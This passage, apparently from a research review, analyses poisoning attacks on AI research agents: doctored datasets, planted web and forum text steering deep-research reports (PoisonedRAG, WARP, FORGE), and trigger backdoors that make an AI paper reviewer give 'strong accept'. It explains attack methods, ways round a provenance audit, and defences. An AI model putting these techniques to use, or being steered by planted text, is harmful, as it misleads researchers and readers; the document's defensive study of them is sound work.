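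The search tool is a more serious limitation for the retrieval rate. The team told the agents to use it before they searched the rest of the internet, and it led directly to the platforms that held the doctored data. However, it returned many datasets for each query, and the agents had to choose among them. When the team tried some of the minimal prompts without the instruction, the agents still looked for datasets with their ordinary tools, but this does not show that they would have found these particular files among everything else on the web. The 84% rate is therefore probably too high for a new upload by an unknown account. The doctored files did come from new accounts under pseudonyms, though, and a determined attacker could put more effort into being found.

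The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the runs. To check its scores, a team member labelled a random tenth of the runs by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.802 for the main experiment and 0.758 for the later test of defences, both good values. But the hand-labelled sample for the main experiment had 45 runs, and at a detection rate of 6%, an agent would have flagged the data in about three of them. The check is therefore better evidence of how well the model recognised successful attacks than of how well it recognised when an agent had flagged the data.

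No independent replication or published rebuttal appears to have come out by early October 2026. Press coverage has mostly been reports on the preprint and comments from the team. The code and prompts are public, and the doctored datasets are available on request behind a password, so another laboratory could repeat the work fairly easily. The closest separate evidence comes from *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, in which Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tools return false information. They argue that the usual tests measure whether an agent can use its tools correctly, but not what happens when the tools mislead it. An agent could therefore score very well on such tests and still accept a doctored file.

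### A scientist persona and a provenance audit

The team tested two defences that any scientist can add to an agent without access to the underlying model. One is a persona, a passage in the agent's standing instructions that describes an intellectually honest, critical and statistically careful scientist. The other keeps this persona and adds a provenance audit. The agent runs five separate checks on each dataset and combines them into one assessment of risk:

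- whether at least one credible publication refers to the dataset;
- how many stars, downloads or citations it has;
- whether simple statistics such as the range and the mean reveal anything odd;
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same or a related topic;
- whether somebody may have manipulated it on purpose.

The team used only the minimal prompts for this test, which had been the most vulnerable, and ran 150 trials under each condition. It also repeated the baseline, in case the companies had updated their models in the meantime.

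| Condition | Agent used the doctored data | Full or partial success | Agent flagged the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Provenance audit | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

Full success fell to 16.67% with the persona and to zero with the audit. The preprint's abstract says that auditing "reduces attack success rate to zero", but this is true only of full success. In 13 of the 150 audited runs, the agent still reported false results, with a caveat or a remark about some fault in the data. A caveat helps, but it can easily get lost when a scientist shortens the write-up to an abstract or another agent summarises it. Although no audited run was a full success, the true rate could be as high as 2.5% by the method the team uses for its other intervals.

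The persona defence alone made agents more cautious about drawing conclusions from the doctored data, but they used the data almost as often as before. With the audit, they mostly left the data out of the analysis. They also recognised deliberate manipulation more often, in 58.67% of runs compared with 14.0% with the persona, while the share in which they blamed an honest error hardly changed.

Claude did comparatively well on the motivation data and badly on hiring, while Codex did best on hiring and worst on traffic stops. Gyevnár and colleagues therefore tried counting a case as detected if at least one of the three agents had flagged it. This raised detection to 72% with the persona and to 96% with the audit. A laboratory that ran all three agents with the audit would catch nearly all of these particular forgeries, but it would also have to deal with false alarms from all three.

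To see which checks mattered most, the team calculated how strongly the score on each one predicted that the agent would rate a dataset as high-risk. The odds of a high-risk rating are the chance that the agent gives one divided by the chance that it does not, and a check's odds ratio is the factor by which those odds rise when its score is one step worse. The odds ratio was about 648 for agreement with other datasets, about 145 for statistical anomalies, about 33 for references in publications, and about 30 for popularity. If an agent would otherwise rate a dataset as high-risk 1% of the time, a score one step worse on agreement with other datasets raises that chance to about 87%, while one step worse on popularity raises it to about 23%.

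The audit's design helps explain these unusually large odds ratios, because the agent bases its final rating on the same scores that the team used to predict that rating. The ratios therefore show how the agent weighed the checks, not how many forgeries each check would catch alone. The team did not run the audit with single checks removed, which would have answered that question. It suspects that the warning about manipulation, which was not among the strongest predictors, helped by prompting the agent to consider the possibility. If so, part of the improvement might come from a single sentence of warning, which a laboratory could easily test.

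### How many alarms would be true

In three of the 150 audited runs (2.0%), the agent advised against using a genuine dataset. Those datasets contained real oddities, and the agent gave these oddities too much weight when it combined the checks. How much a 2% false alarm rate matters depends on what share of datasets are poisoned, which nobody knows.

If one dataset in 1,000 is poisoned and agents audit 100,000 datasets, the audit flags 77 of the 100 poisoned ones and misses 23. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 genuine ones, or 1,998. Only 77 of the 2,075 alarms, about 4%, are true. If one dataset in 20 were poisoned, about two thirds of the alarms would be true.

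The example treats the 2% as a rate per dataset, but the team counted runs, and an agent can look at several datasets in one run. The 2% also comes from only three cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5.7%. At those two rates, about 10% and 1% of alarms, respectively, would be true.

Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An agent that can choose between several good datasets loses little by avoiding one of them. The harm is greater when the dataset is the only one on its subject, or when a platform removes files or accuses uploaders because of an alarm. In those cases, a person should look at the evidence first.

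False alarms would probably be more common for genuine datasets that are new and have unexpected results. A small laboratory's first published measurements have no citations and few downloads. If they also contradict earlier work, the dataset does badly on three of the five checks, including the most heavily weighted one. An audit of this kind favours data that agree with published work, which is sensible for spotting crude forgeries but penalises genuine results that are unexpected. The experiment did not include any genuine datasets chosen to test this.

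### Forged popularity and other answers to the audit

The person who doctored the data did not try to get past the audit. A real attacker could try to, because the audit is a set of written instructions that the team has published. In an interview for *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet* (2026), an article on the Hungarian science news site Qubit, Gyevnár himself named the audit's main weakness, which is that it relies on easily manipulated signs of trust such as GitHub stars and download counts.

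Except for GitHub, the platforms in the experiment count every download, including the dataset owner's own. Fake accounts can add stars and upvotes. Popularity can also raise a dataset in the search results, so faking it makes agents more likely to find the dataset and to trust it. Honest agents then add to the count each time they download it. After a while, much of the popularity would come from many independent users who had chosen the dataset without checking it.

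References in publications take more effort to forge, but the bixonimania preprints show that it is possible. An attacker could post a preprint that uses the doctored data and wait for other authors to cite it, and this check requires only one credible publication. Some agents in the main experiment also credited a doctored dataset with a citation it did not have, and an agent could make the same mistake during an audit. A program that searches the paper's reference list for the dataset's exact address would be more reliable than the agent's judgment.

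Simple statistics revealed signs of tampering such as impossible values and columns in which every value was equally common. A more careful attacker would remove these signs. Agreement with other datasets is harder to fake, because the attacker wants to support a conclusion that the genuine data do not. Comparison with other datasets is less reliable when few exist, and it might also fail if the attacker published several doctored files that agreed with one another. The experiment did not test that, since only one false version was available at a time.

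The 77% detection rate therefore applies to an attacker who does not know about the audit or does not bother to evade it. That describes many possible attackers, and the audit takes few enough resources to be worth running. Nobody has measured how well it works against an attacker who has read it.

### Certificates of origin and records of use

Gyevnár and colleagues expect citations and download counts to become less trustworthy as AI systems produce more of both. They propose that trusted third parties certify that datasets are real, especially in fields where data are easy to invent and expensive to collect. They also point out that AI-run analyses have no public register like those for clinical trials. Such a register would record the agent and the user behind each analysis.

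A simpler safeguard protects a file from changes after publication. IEEE Spectrum describes a proposal to prevent anyone from swapping images in a collection after its release. A publisher can make such changes detectable with a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file's content and changes if the content is altered. A checksum would reveal a file switched under the old name, but it would not stop the attack in this experiment, because the attacker publishes a separate copy with its own valid checksum.

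A certificate would need to name who collected the data. The doctored fertility table could not then carry a valid certificate from the organisations whose figures it supposedly contains, and an agent could notice that it was missing. But honest scientists also merge and clean other people's data, and their versions would lack the original certificate too. They would have to publish a record of each change, so that an agent could repeat the steps from the certified original and check that the result matches. A certificate also cannot guarantee that the measurements are true, because a company could sign misleading data with its real name, although it would then be easier to hold responsible.

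If scientists recorded where their data came from, it would be easier to repair the damage after somebody exposes a forgery. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that the tools for keeping such records are mature, but agents seldom use them in a way that lets an outsider check a claim. The survey also mentions a proposal for a central register in which scientists would record AI-generated hypotheses before testing them. This would make it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results, but it would not catch a doctored dataset, because an honest scientist can register a hypothesis and then test it on false data.

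*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves the steps of each analysis and has separate audit agents check the saved record for mistakes. In one test, its developers had the same auditor check 50 claims from each of three research agents against the agents' records. The auditor was more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of the other two. The developers also used audit agents to detect internet downloads that a task's rules did not allow. This kind of auditor can establish which file an agent used and what the agent did with it, but not whether the numbers in the file are true. An agent misled by doctored data could therefore leave a record with no visible mistakes.

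If every published paper came with such a record, journals could search for all the work that relied on a dataset later shown to be false. Gyevnár told Qubit that he was not too optimistic about tracing every affected study, because too few papers state exactly which data they used and how.

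## Edited web pages that steer AI-written reports

A doctored dataset or false text on a web page misleads a research agent only if the agent retrieves it and then relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) formalizes these two requirements. The retrieval condition is that the search step fetches the planted text for the question at hand. The generation condition is that the language model gives the attacker's answer once it has the text. The team describes its work as the first attack of this kind on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved documents.

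### Five passages among 2.7 million

The search program in a RAG system, called a retriever, converts the question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers. Similar meanings give similar lists, and the retriever gives the model the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. For each of 100 factual questions, Zou and colleagues chose a wrong answer and added five passages supporting it to a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The attacker knew the question but could not see the collection, the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model and five passages retrieved per question, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. The rates on two other collections were 99% and 91%.

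Meeting only one of the conditions rarely works. Passages that merely repeated the question took all five retrieval places, but they contained no answer and produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Text written only to force the model's answer never reached the model and succeeded 2% of the time.

The 97% comes from conditions that strongly favored the attacker. About 96% of the passages the model received were planted, so although the true answer may have been in the collection, the false claim was nearly as unopposed as bixonimania. When the team used plain false passages with nothing added to attract the retriever, these made up about half of what the model received and still succeeded for 69% of the questions. In a follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attacker could plant only one text per question and still manipulate the answers.

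In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker had to know the question, and each question had one short answer. A research agent breaks a broad question into many searches whose wording no outsider can predict, which should make it much harder to get a poisoned page retrieved.

### Why different searches return the same pages

In May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech described a way around this problem in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied deep-research agents, which search the web many times for one question and write a long report with citations. With their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), an attacker needs no new page and only adds a sentence or two to one that agents already retrieve often, such as a Reddit thread, where anyone can reply.

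An agent may phrase its searches in a dozen ways, but a search engine treats most of them as the same request. For example, a long thread of customer complaints about cancelling an internet contract matches searches about cancellation fees, phone numbers and the steps involved.

To measure this, the team defined a page's recurrence as the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it, so a page retrieved for 8 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 73%. The team gave 176 questions, divided into 11 groups, to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. STORM retrieved 163 pages from these sites for at least two questions in the same group, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink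 retrieved one YouTube page for all 11 questions that compared two particular vacuum cleaners.

Some of this overlap comes from how the team wrote the questions. A language model produced ten rewordings of each starting question, and each group contains one to three starting questions with their rewordings. The measurement is therefore good evidence that an attacker does not need to know a question's wording, but weaker evidence that one page reaches people who want to know different things. The team also chose subjects where it expected agents to use such pages.

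A later experiment used a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements. Co-STORM received an altered search result for 21.5% of these questions, compared with 61% in the main experiment, and it mentioned an invented supplement in 10% of its reports.

### How often the planted name reached the report

The team wrote a program that sits between the agent and the search engine, so it did not alter any live pages. The program adds the attacker's text only when the search returns the target page. In the main test, this text was about 13 words recommending an invented product, service or business. The program added it to the snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result.

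| System | Pages altered | Agent received an altered page | Invented name in report, all runs | Invented name in report, when the agent received an altered page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 32.8% | 41.7% |

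Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* reported success rates of 38% to 51% with one altered page and 42% to 62% with several. Those figures are correct for runs in which the agent received an altered page, but over all runs the rates were 22% to 37% and 33% to 46%. The abstract of the paper it covers is less precise, giving 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. A literature review by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Security of Deep Research Agents*, repeats that description.

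In the table, attempts to insert the invented name, the attacker's main goal, failed at a higher rate at the generation condition than at the retrieval condition in all three systems. With one altered page, 39% of Co-STORM's runs never received the text, and 49% of the runs that did receive it left the name out. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that retrieval is the bottleneck, which is true of citations in Co-STORM, since it cited the altered page every time it received it.

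The set-up gave the attacker two advantages. The team picked each target page from a log of what that system had retrieved in earlier, unaltered runs, whereas a real attacker would have to guess from their own searches. The added words also always appeared in the snippet, but a real search engine decides which lines of a thread to show. A second test removed the snippet advantage by adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, three threads for each group of questions. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

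Success also depended on the subject. When the agents received the altered page, they mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was less likely to accept an unknown currency. A leading investment would normally appear in other sources, while a towing firm in Minneapolis might not.

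### Commercial agents and attempts at defence

The team could not test the attack on commercial agents without publishing false text on the live web, so it put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and counted how often they cited user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748), compared with 17% to 19% for the open-source systems. OpenAI's product looks much less exposed, but an agent can be influenced by a page it reads and doesn't cite, and outsiders cannot see what these products retrieve.

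None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed carried out a poisoning attack on a commercial product all the way from the search to the finished report. The doctored-dataset experiment did, but with data files instead of web pages. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal test on the live web. The makers of a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews and rankings of it. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices. Like the bixonimania case, this test gives no success rate.

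Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of defence. The simplest was to block eight sites with user-written content, which stops the attack on those sites. They warn in the abstract that this degrades the reports, but Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scores don't reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible for restaurant tips.

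A perplexity filter worked no better here than against the false medical abstracts, and it would have removed genuine forum comments first. Comparing finished reports did not help either. Because the attack changed only a sentence or two, a poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports in the same group resembled one another. The team calculated that screening every retrieved page with a language model would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but it did not test how many planted texts this would catch.

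### How a planted document changes the next question

WARP inserts a name into a report but leaves the rest much the same. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on the agent's plan. Many deep-research agents begin with a quick search, use the results to list narrower questions, and then search for each of these. Findings from one round can suggest questions for the next. A false document that turns up early can therefore influence later searches, which may return more of the attacker's documents.

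Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker wants the report to claim that the mainstream approach, magnetic confinement, has failed and that sonofusion, which uses sound waves, is taking over. Five planted articles each argue for one step of this story and treat the earlier articles' conclusions as established. An agent that finds some of them in its first search adds a question about sonofusion to its list. Searching for that question is more likely to return the planted articles because they cover exactly this subject, and the agent takes their agreement as support from several sources. In this run, about 77% of the agent's narrower questions followed the attacker's story.

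Counting a report as simply poisoned or clean would hide how far the damage goes, so the team devised a measure called PRISM. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report, sorts them into five types, and judges whether each one matches a claim in the planted documents. Each type has a weight:

- 4 for a factual claim, which a reader can check;
- 5 for a recommendation;
- 6 for a judgment of quality;
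- 7 for a claim about causes;
- 8 for framing, meaning a claim that sets how the reader sees the whole subject.

PRISM is the total weight of the matching claims divided by the total weight of all 30. Suppose a report has 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, with a total weight of 160. If five of the factual claims come from the attacker, PRISM is 20/160, or 12.5%. If five of the framing claims come from the attacker instead, PRISM is 40/160, or 25%.

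The team chose these weights by judgment and did not calibrate them on readers. Other weightings changed the size of the scores but not the overall pattern. In 284 of 300 cases, human annotators agreed with the model on whether a claim matched the planted documents.

### Results and controls for FORGE

The main tests used GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, with 25 questions in five categories. For each search, a program added the planted documents to the real web results, ranked them all by relevance, and kept only the original number of results, so a planted document could reach the agent only by displacing a real page. With five planted documents, the average PRISM score was 26.4%. It was highest for trend forecasts (35.1%) and factual surveys (33.5%) and lowest for method comparisons (14.2%), where the structure of the task probably leaves less room for a new story.

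On a subset of ten questions, FORGE scored 38.5%, compared with 23.0% for PoisonedRAG's method. FORGE's score fell to 27.9% without the links between documents, and runs with no attack scored zero. The ten questions were evidently easier to attack than the full set of 25.

These comparisons don't show whether the damage came from the changed questions or from more false text in each search. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues saved the lists of narrower questions from runs with one and with five planted documents. They reran each list with one or five planted documents available to its searches.

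| Origin of the list of questions | One planted document in the searches | Five planted documents in the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

When the list of questions was lightly affected, adding four more false documents made no difference to the PRISM score. The list from the heavily poisoned run raised the score by almost nine points even with a single planted document. This is good evidence that the questions matter more than the amount of false text, though the two reinforce each other. The bottom right cell nearly repeats the main experiment but scored three points higher, so differences of that size may be chance.

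More rounds of research left the false story in place and made it harder to spot. In a shallow report on industrial policy, the agent openly named the attacker's invented theories. In a deeper report on the same question, it no longer called them theories and presented their content as ordinary mechanisms and measurements, which readers have less reason to question than an unfamiliar theory.

The attack was weaker on two other open-source agents. The average PRISM score on the same ten questions was 7.5% for Perplexica and 15.9% for DeerFlow, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 17.0 points, so some reports were almost clean and others badly affected. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures are an upper bound, because their simulation had no spam filter and did not favor well-known sites. The planted pages were also candidates in every search, which is not guaranteed for a new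 website.

### Holding the agent to the original question

Because the edited pages do their damage mainly by changing the agent's plan, the team tested a defence at the planning step. Root Query Anchoring repeats the user's original question to the agent each time it draws up new questions. On the ten-question subset, this lowered PRISM from 38.5% to 18.3%. The best of the other defences, which retrieved more documents per search, reached 23.9%. Root Query Anchoring also raised the reports' quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because the score rewards staying on the subject.

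Anchoring works best when the attacker's story leads away from the original question. Luo and colleagues tested an attack that stays on topic. The attacker invents a measure of quality on which the favoured option does well, and the agent adopts it as one of the criteria for its comparison. In 3,520 simulated runs, this made the attacker's option the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. Anchoring did not stop the attack, because asking how the options do on the new measure is still relevant to the original question.

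Agents can also check a claim against other sources, but an attacker can supply those as well. Bi and colleagues gave ten agents the same false claim about an invented brand in three forms: as a bare assertion, embedded in an ordinary guide or ranking, and backed by apparent certificates, reports and user feedback. The agents were worse at recognising false evidence when it appeared better supported. They checked more when told to be cautious, but an agent that had already accepted the claim rarely dropped it as a result.

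### From product tips to literature reviews

Most of these questions were about products, services and general knowledge, whereas a literature review draws on different sources. Readers can comment on a Reddit thread but cannot add text to somebody else's published article. WARP therefore cannot affect a tool that searches only an index of papers. An agent that also searches the open web could block forums without losing much useful material when it writes about a topic such as protein folding. In the Cornell Tech experiment, the agents found almost no recurring user-written pages for questions about weight-loss supplements, presumably because other sources filled the results.

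To poison an index of papers, an attacker has to add a new document to it. Gyevnár and colleagues expect this to be harder than uploading a dataset, because preprint servers are tightening their rules and a fake paper needs distinctive words for a search to find it. In 2024, the bixonimania preprints got onto a preprint server and had such words.

Once a false paper is in the index, many different searches could return it. In a narrow field, almost any search returns the same few papers and surveys. An attacker cannot edit these but could write a new survey that matches just as many searches. Its ranking would depend on the tool, and one that favours heavily cited work would put a new preprint far down the list.

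The mechanism behind FORGE probably carries over to literature reviews better than WARP does, because reviewing a literature involves following leads from one paper to the next. Suppose a planted preprint attributes a well-studied disease to a mechanism with an invented name. The agent's first search also returns many sound papers that contradict the claim. But if the agent then searches for the invented name, it finds only the attacker's papers.

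The factual surveys in the FORGE experiment most resemble a literature review, and they were among the most vulnerable. A related-work section, which compares a paper with earlier ones, is closer to a comparison of methods, which resisted better. But both PRISM and a count of invented names would miss the most damaging faults in such a section, which are omitting an important earlier paper and crediting its result to somebody else. An AI reviewer that retrieves papers to judge a manuscript's novelty would be exposed to the same omissions.

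Both WARP and FORGE ran on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may handle conflicting sources differently, so the results may not apply to them.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that plants false papers in a scholarly search tool and measures the effect on the literature review. Existing tests of such tools don't include an attacker. *PaperAsk* (2025) examines how reliably language models find and read papers. *ScholarQuest* (2026) scores agents on whether they find papers relevant to a query. By design, its labels don't reflect a paper's quality, so a fabricated paper on the right subject would count as a correct find.

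*ScholarQuest* includes its own search system and a fixed set of questions, which would make the missing experiment fairly easy. A laboratory could add false papers to a private copy of its collection, have an agent write the same review from the clean and altered collections, and compare which papers each review cites and what it claims about them.

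## Poisoned training data for an AI reviewer

Removing a false paper from a search collection keeps it out of later searches but does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. The damage is especially hard to notice if the attacker has planted a backdoor, which makes an AI reviewer recommend acceptance whenever a paper contains a chosen trigger but judge other papers normally. Wang and colleagues include backdoors in their survey of attacks on AI peer review, but their own tests on real submissions used existing models without training them further. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoored reviewer, and they believe they were the first to test one.

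### How a model learns a backdoor

To train an AI reviewer, a developer gives a language model thousands of papers with their reviews. For each paper, the training program calculates a loss, a number that is high if the model considers the real review unlikely and low if it considers the review likely. The program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss. With a backdoor, the total loss has two parts:

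L = Σ ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · Σ ℓ(F(x′), y′)

The first sum covers the clean examples, in which x is a paper and y is its honest review. The second covers the poisoned examples, in which x′ is a paper containing the trigger and y′ is the review the attacker wants. F is the model, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target review. λ is the weight of the poisoned examples relative to the clean ones. A developer who doesn't know about the poison treats all examples alike, so λ is 1.

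The model can make both sums small because it can use the trigger to distinguish which papers to treat differently. Recommending every paper would raise the first sum, while ignoring the trigger would keep the second high. The total is lowest when the model learns to review papers honestly unless they contain the trigger, and to recommend those that do.

A small number of poisoned examples can have a large influence early in training. Suppose there are 90 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, and the loss is computed only on the verdict. The model gives the correct verdict a probability of 50% on each clean paper, for a loss of 0.69. On each poisoned paper it gives the attacker's verdict a probability of only 1%, for a loss of 4.6. The poisoned examples account for 46 of a total loss of about 108, or more than 40%. This share shrinks as the model learns to give the attacker's verdict on the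 poisoned papers.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that contain the planted trigger and review. The attack success rate is the share of test papers with the trigger that receive the attacker's intended verdict. Clean utility measures how well the model still reviews papers without the trigger. The attacker wants clean utility to stay high, because a conference would soon stop using an AI reviewer that handled ordinary papers badly.

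### A reviewer that gives "strong accept" on cue

In *AutoBackdoor*, an AI agent carries out most of the attack. It invents a trigger that suits the subject, writes poisoned examples, discards those that sound unnatural, and starts the training. For the reviewing task, Li and colleagues collected 5,000 papers with reviews from ICLR 2023 to 2025. They kept only papers with a meta-review (a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion) and dropped very short reviews, which left 2,247 paper-review pairs.

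The team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, an openly available model that accepts very long inputs. In the poisoned examples, the paper contained a trigger and the review recommended "strong accept" regardless of the paper's quality. One trigger was a single natural-sounding sentence, and the other was a longer passage. The team then inserted the triggers into 100 ICLR papers that the model had not seen and counted how often it recommended "strong accept".

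The attack succeeded much more often when the model learned to review before it learned the backdoor. When it learned both at once, the attack succeeded in less than 23% of cases, even at a poisoning rate of 50%. The team calls this training "from scratch", although Qwen was already a capable general-purpose model. When the model first learned from honest reviews and then had a second round of training that included the poison, the success rate at the same poisoning rate rose to 56% with the sentence and 51% with the longer passage. With only 100 test papers, this difference between the triggers could easily be chance.

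At lower rates, the sentence worked much less often. It succeeded in 8% of cases at a 10% poisoning rate, 21% at 30% and 32% at 40%.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has to know how to review before a backdoor can take hold. The clean utility scores fit this explanation. They were 0.65 to 0.85 for the models that had first learned from honest reviews and 0.21 to 0.52 for the others, which apparently had not learned to review well even without a trigger.

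These figures measure how often the model agreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a paper's content and verdict. GPT-4o is a poor standard. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) found that it gave papers an average of 7.7 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 5.4. Its recommendation matched that of at least one human reviewer in only 23.8% of cases. The poisoned model's utility of 0.85 therefore measures its agreement with a lenient reviewer rather than the quality of its reviews.

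The paper also does not directly report how often the poisoned model gave "strong accept" to papers without the trigger sentence. If it did so for 20% of them, the trigger sentence would have raised the rate by only 36 percentage points.

### Retraining on honest reviews

Li and colleagues tried only one defence on the reviewer, further training on honest reviews that it had not seen before. This reduced the success rate of the sentence trigger to zero at all four poisoning rates. Zero successes in 100 papers is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, but the drop from 56% is far too large to be chance.

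Defences did much worse on the paper's two other main tasks. In one, a trigger made the model recommend a particular fast-food chain, and in the other it made the model state a falsehood about a company. Further training lowered the attack's success rate from 96% to 73% on the first task and from 98% to 69% on the second. Three other methods left it between 71% and 93%: removing the model's less important internal connections, trying to suppress suspicious behaviour while the model wrote, and trying to make its internal processing more stable. When asked to pick out suspicious prompts in the recommendation task, GPT-4 caught only 5% to 8% of those with an agent-written trigger.

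Li and colleagues infer that backdoors in complex tasks such as reviewing are fragile, but they used a different kind of retraining data for reviewing. They retrained the model on honest examples of reviewing, the task the attacker had corrupted, whereas for the other two tasks they used 200 general examples unrelated to restaurants or companies. Retraining on honest restaurant recommendations might have removed the fast-food backdoor just as well.

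Together, the experiments suggest that the most recent training matters most. Poisoning often worked even after the reviewer had been trained on honest reviews, but later training on honest reviews removed the backdoor. A developer who regularly retrains a reviewer on trustworthy reviews might therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, and an attacker would do best to poison the latest batch of training data.

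### Why reviewing was harder to corrupt

With 200 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the fast-food backdoor succeeded in 94% to 96% of tests on three open models. The backdoor for a false claim about a company succeeded in 98% and 100% of tests on two of the models and 63% on the third. The reviewing backdoor never succeeded in more than 56% of tests, even with a much higher share of poisoned examples.

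Li and colleagues suspect that the trigger is weaker in papers because papers are long. A trigger makes up much of a one-sentence restaurant request, but a trigger sentence is a tiny part of a paper with thousands of words. They did not test this by varying the papers' length, and one of their results fits the explanation poorly, since the longer trigger took up more of the paper but worked no better.

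The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also ten times lower for reviewing than for restaurant recommendations. The attacker's goal was harder to reach as well, because the reviewer had to give an extreme verdict that could contradict everything else in the paper, while a restaurant recommendation only had to mention one name sensibly.

The reviewing experiment also had a training limit of one million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collection in which ICLR papers average about 10,000 tokens each, so the limit would cover only about 100 full papers. The team must have used a small part of its 2,247 pairs or shortened the papers heavily. Either could have weakened the backdoor, and it is unclear how many poisoned papers the model was trained on.

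### Which AI reviewers learn from public reviews

Whether anyone could poison half of an AI reviewer's training data depends on where the data come from. Idahl and Ahmadi trained OpenReviewer on about 79,000 reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers, which they selected from 141,000 reviews on OpenReview. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepReviewer-14B on 13,378 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and their reviews. They report that an earlier system, CycleReviewer, was trained on ICLR 2024 reviews.

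Newer systems still rely on the same archive. *ProReviewer* (2026) trains and validates on 4,011 ICLR 2025 papers, and *PaperCritic* (2026) uses about 1,000 ICLR submissions with 23,000 separate comments by people and language models. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) adds NeurIPS and ICML, and criticises earlier training sets as small and limited to a short period. That concentration would also help an attacker, who could reach several AI reviewers by poisoning one or two years of data from a single conference.

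Developers favour ICLR because its records are unusually complete. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), it is the only major machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions, including rejections. The AI reviewer in that paper was OpenAI's o4-mini with instructions based on the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. Its developers used ICLR decisions only to check the reviewer's results, not to train it.

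Many other systems also use general-purpose models without training them on reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several that divide the work among a group of such models. Poisoned reviews could affect these systems only if they entered the general models' much larger training sets.

*EchoReview* (2026) instead uses passages in later papers that cite earlier work, with 16,306 training samples from five conferences. To poison this data, an attacker would have to publish papers that praise the work they want to favour, which takes longer than writing a review but doesn't require access to a conference's reviewing system.

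### Who could supply half of the data

An ordinary reviewer could not poison half of OpenReviewer's training set, which is about 39,500 reviews, or more than half of all the reviews written for ICLR 2026. Each poisoned example also requires a paper with the trigger and a review with the verdict the attacker wants, so authors and reviewers would have to cooperate on thousands of papers.

Simple statistics would probably expose poisoning on this scale. The average rating in Zhu and colleagues' training data is 5.18 out of 10. Replacing half the ratings with 10s would raise it to about 7.6. Replacing 1% would raise it only to 5.23, a change too small to notice.

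Developers' filters would not stop a careful attacker. Idahl and Ahmadi removed unusually long and short reviews and kept those whose reviewers said they were confident. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to check for contradictions and missing parts. A dishonest reviewer can write a complete, consistent review of normal length and claim to be confident.

People who handle the data after the conference have far more power. Someone who prepares a training set, or uploads a doctored copy under a convincing description, can change as much of it as they like. An attacker could also publish a trained reviewer that already contains the backdoor. Any of these people could carry out an attack that requires poisoning 50% of the data.

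Language models that help produce the training data could also poison it. ProReviewer first learned from examples produced by a larger model, and Zhu and colleagues used Qwen and Gemini models to rewrite human reviews and add intermediate reasoning. A hidden bias in such a model could affect a large part of the training set even if every original review was honest.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

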